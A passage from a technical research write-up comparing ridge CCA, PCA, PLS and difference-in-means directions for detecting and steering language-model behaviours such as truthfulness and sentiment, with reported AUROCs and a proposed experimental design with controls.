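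w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀),

where Σ_W is the covariance within each class and m₁ − m₀ is the difference in means. Apart from their length, these are the ridge CCA weights. The researchers tried 13 values of λ and also included the difference in means itself (one-component PLS).

Detection was best when λ was about one to three times the average variance per dimension. AUROCs were then 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which puts the direction much closer to the difference in means.

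For a fair comparison, steering effects were measured at the same amount of change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. With λ chosen on one set of reviews, the resulting direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference in means on another set, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for detection and steering matched.

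The experiment did not include PCA, vary the number of labels or measure stability.

### Designing the full comparison

A fuller experiment could use one open model and two behaviours, such as refusal and a number in the model's output. It would need about 10,000 labelled responses from at least 50 prompt families, with ten families reserved for the final test. The researcher would fit every method to the same samples of 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 labels, and repeat each sample size with different families.

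Comparing methods requires several sample sizes because the best method can change with the number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that the last token alone gave the best probe with 100 labels, while learned weights over several tokens did better with 10,000.

PCA should also have access to a large set of unlabelled activations, such as 200,000. For a fair comparison, the other methods should have access to them too.

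| Method | Use of labels | Use of unlabelled activations | Setting to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | Sign | Find the component | None |
| PCA with selection | Choose one component and its sign | Find the components | Number of candidates |
| PCA with regression | Weight the components | Find the components | Number of components |
| PLS | Find the components | Centre and scale | Number of components |
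| Ridge CCA | Estimate σ | Estimate Σ | λ |

The comparison should use the same number of components for each method. With one behaviour score, ridge CCA returns a single direction, so the fairest comparison is with one-component PLS and a single principal component. PLS with ten components should be compared with regression on ten principal components. With several behaviour scores, all three methods can return the same number of directions.

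Each method should receive the same activations after the same centring, scaling and removal of extreme tokens. Since scaling affects the methods differently, the researcher should run the whole analysis once on centred activations in their original units and once on standardised ones. The researcher should use the inner cross-validation folds to choose the layer and settings, trying the same number of combinations for each method.

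The results need three separate scores:

- **Detection:** AUROC or R² on the reserved families, with a permutation test that repeats the whole search.
- **Stability:** the cosine between directions fitted to separate families at a fixed layer, compared with the same cosine for shuffled labels.
- **Steering:** the change in behaviour on reserved prompts at a fixed change in predictions on unrelated text.

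Steering also needs its own controls. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two control directions. One is fitted to shuffled labels, which shows how much effect the fitting procedure produces by itself. The other is drawn at random with the same covariance as the activations, which shows whether any direction typical of the activations would work as well. A random direction drawn with equal variance in every dimension would be too easy to beat, because it would mostly point where activations vary little.

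The detection and stability tests can reuse stored activations, so they require little new work beyond labelling. The steering test requires new responses. Testing five methods at four sample sizes, with six steering strengths and 200 prompts each, would take 24,000 responses per behaviour, not counting controls or repeated samples.
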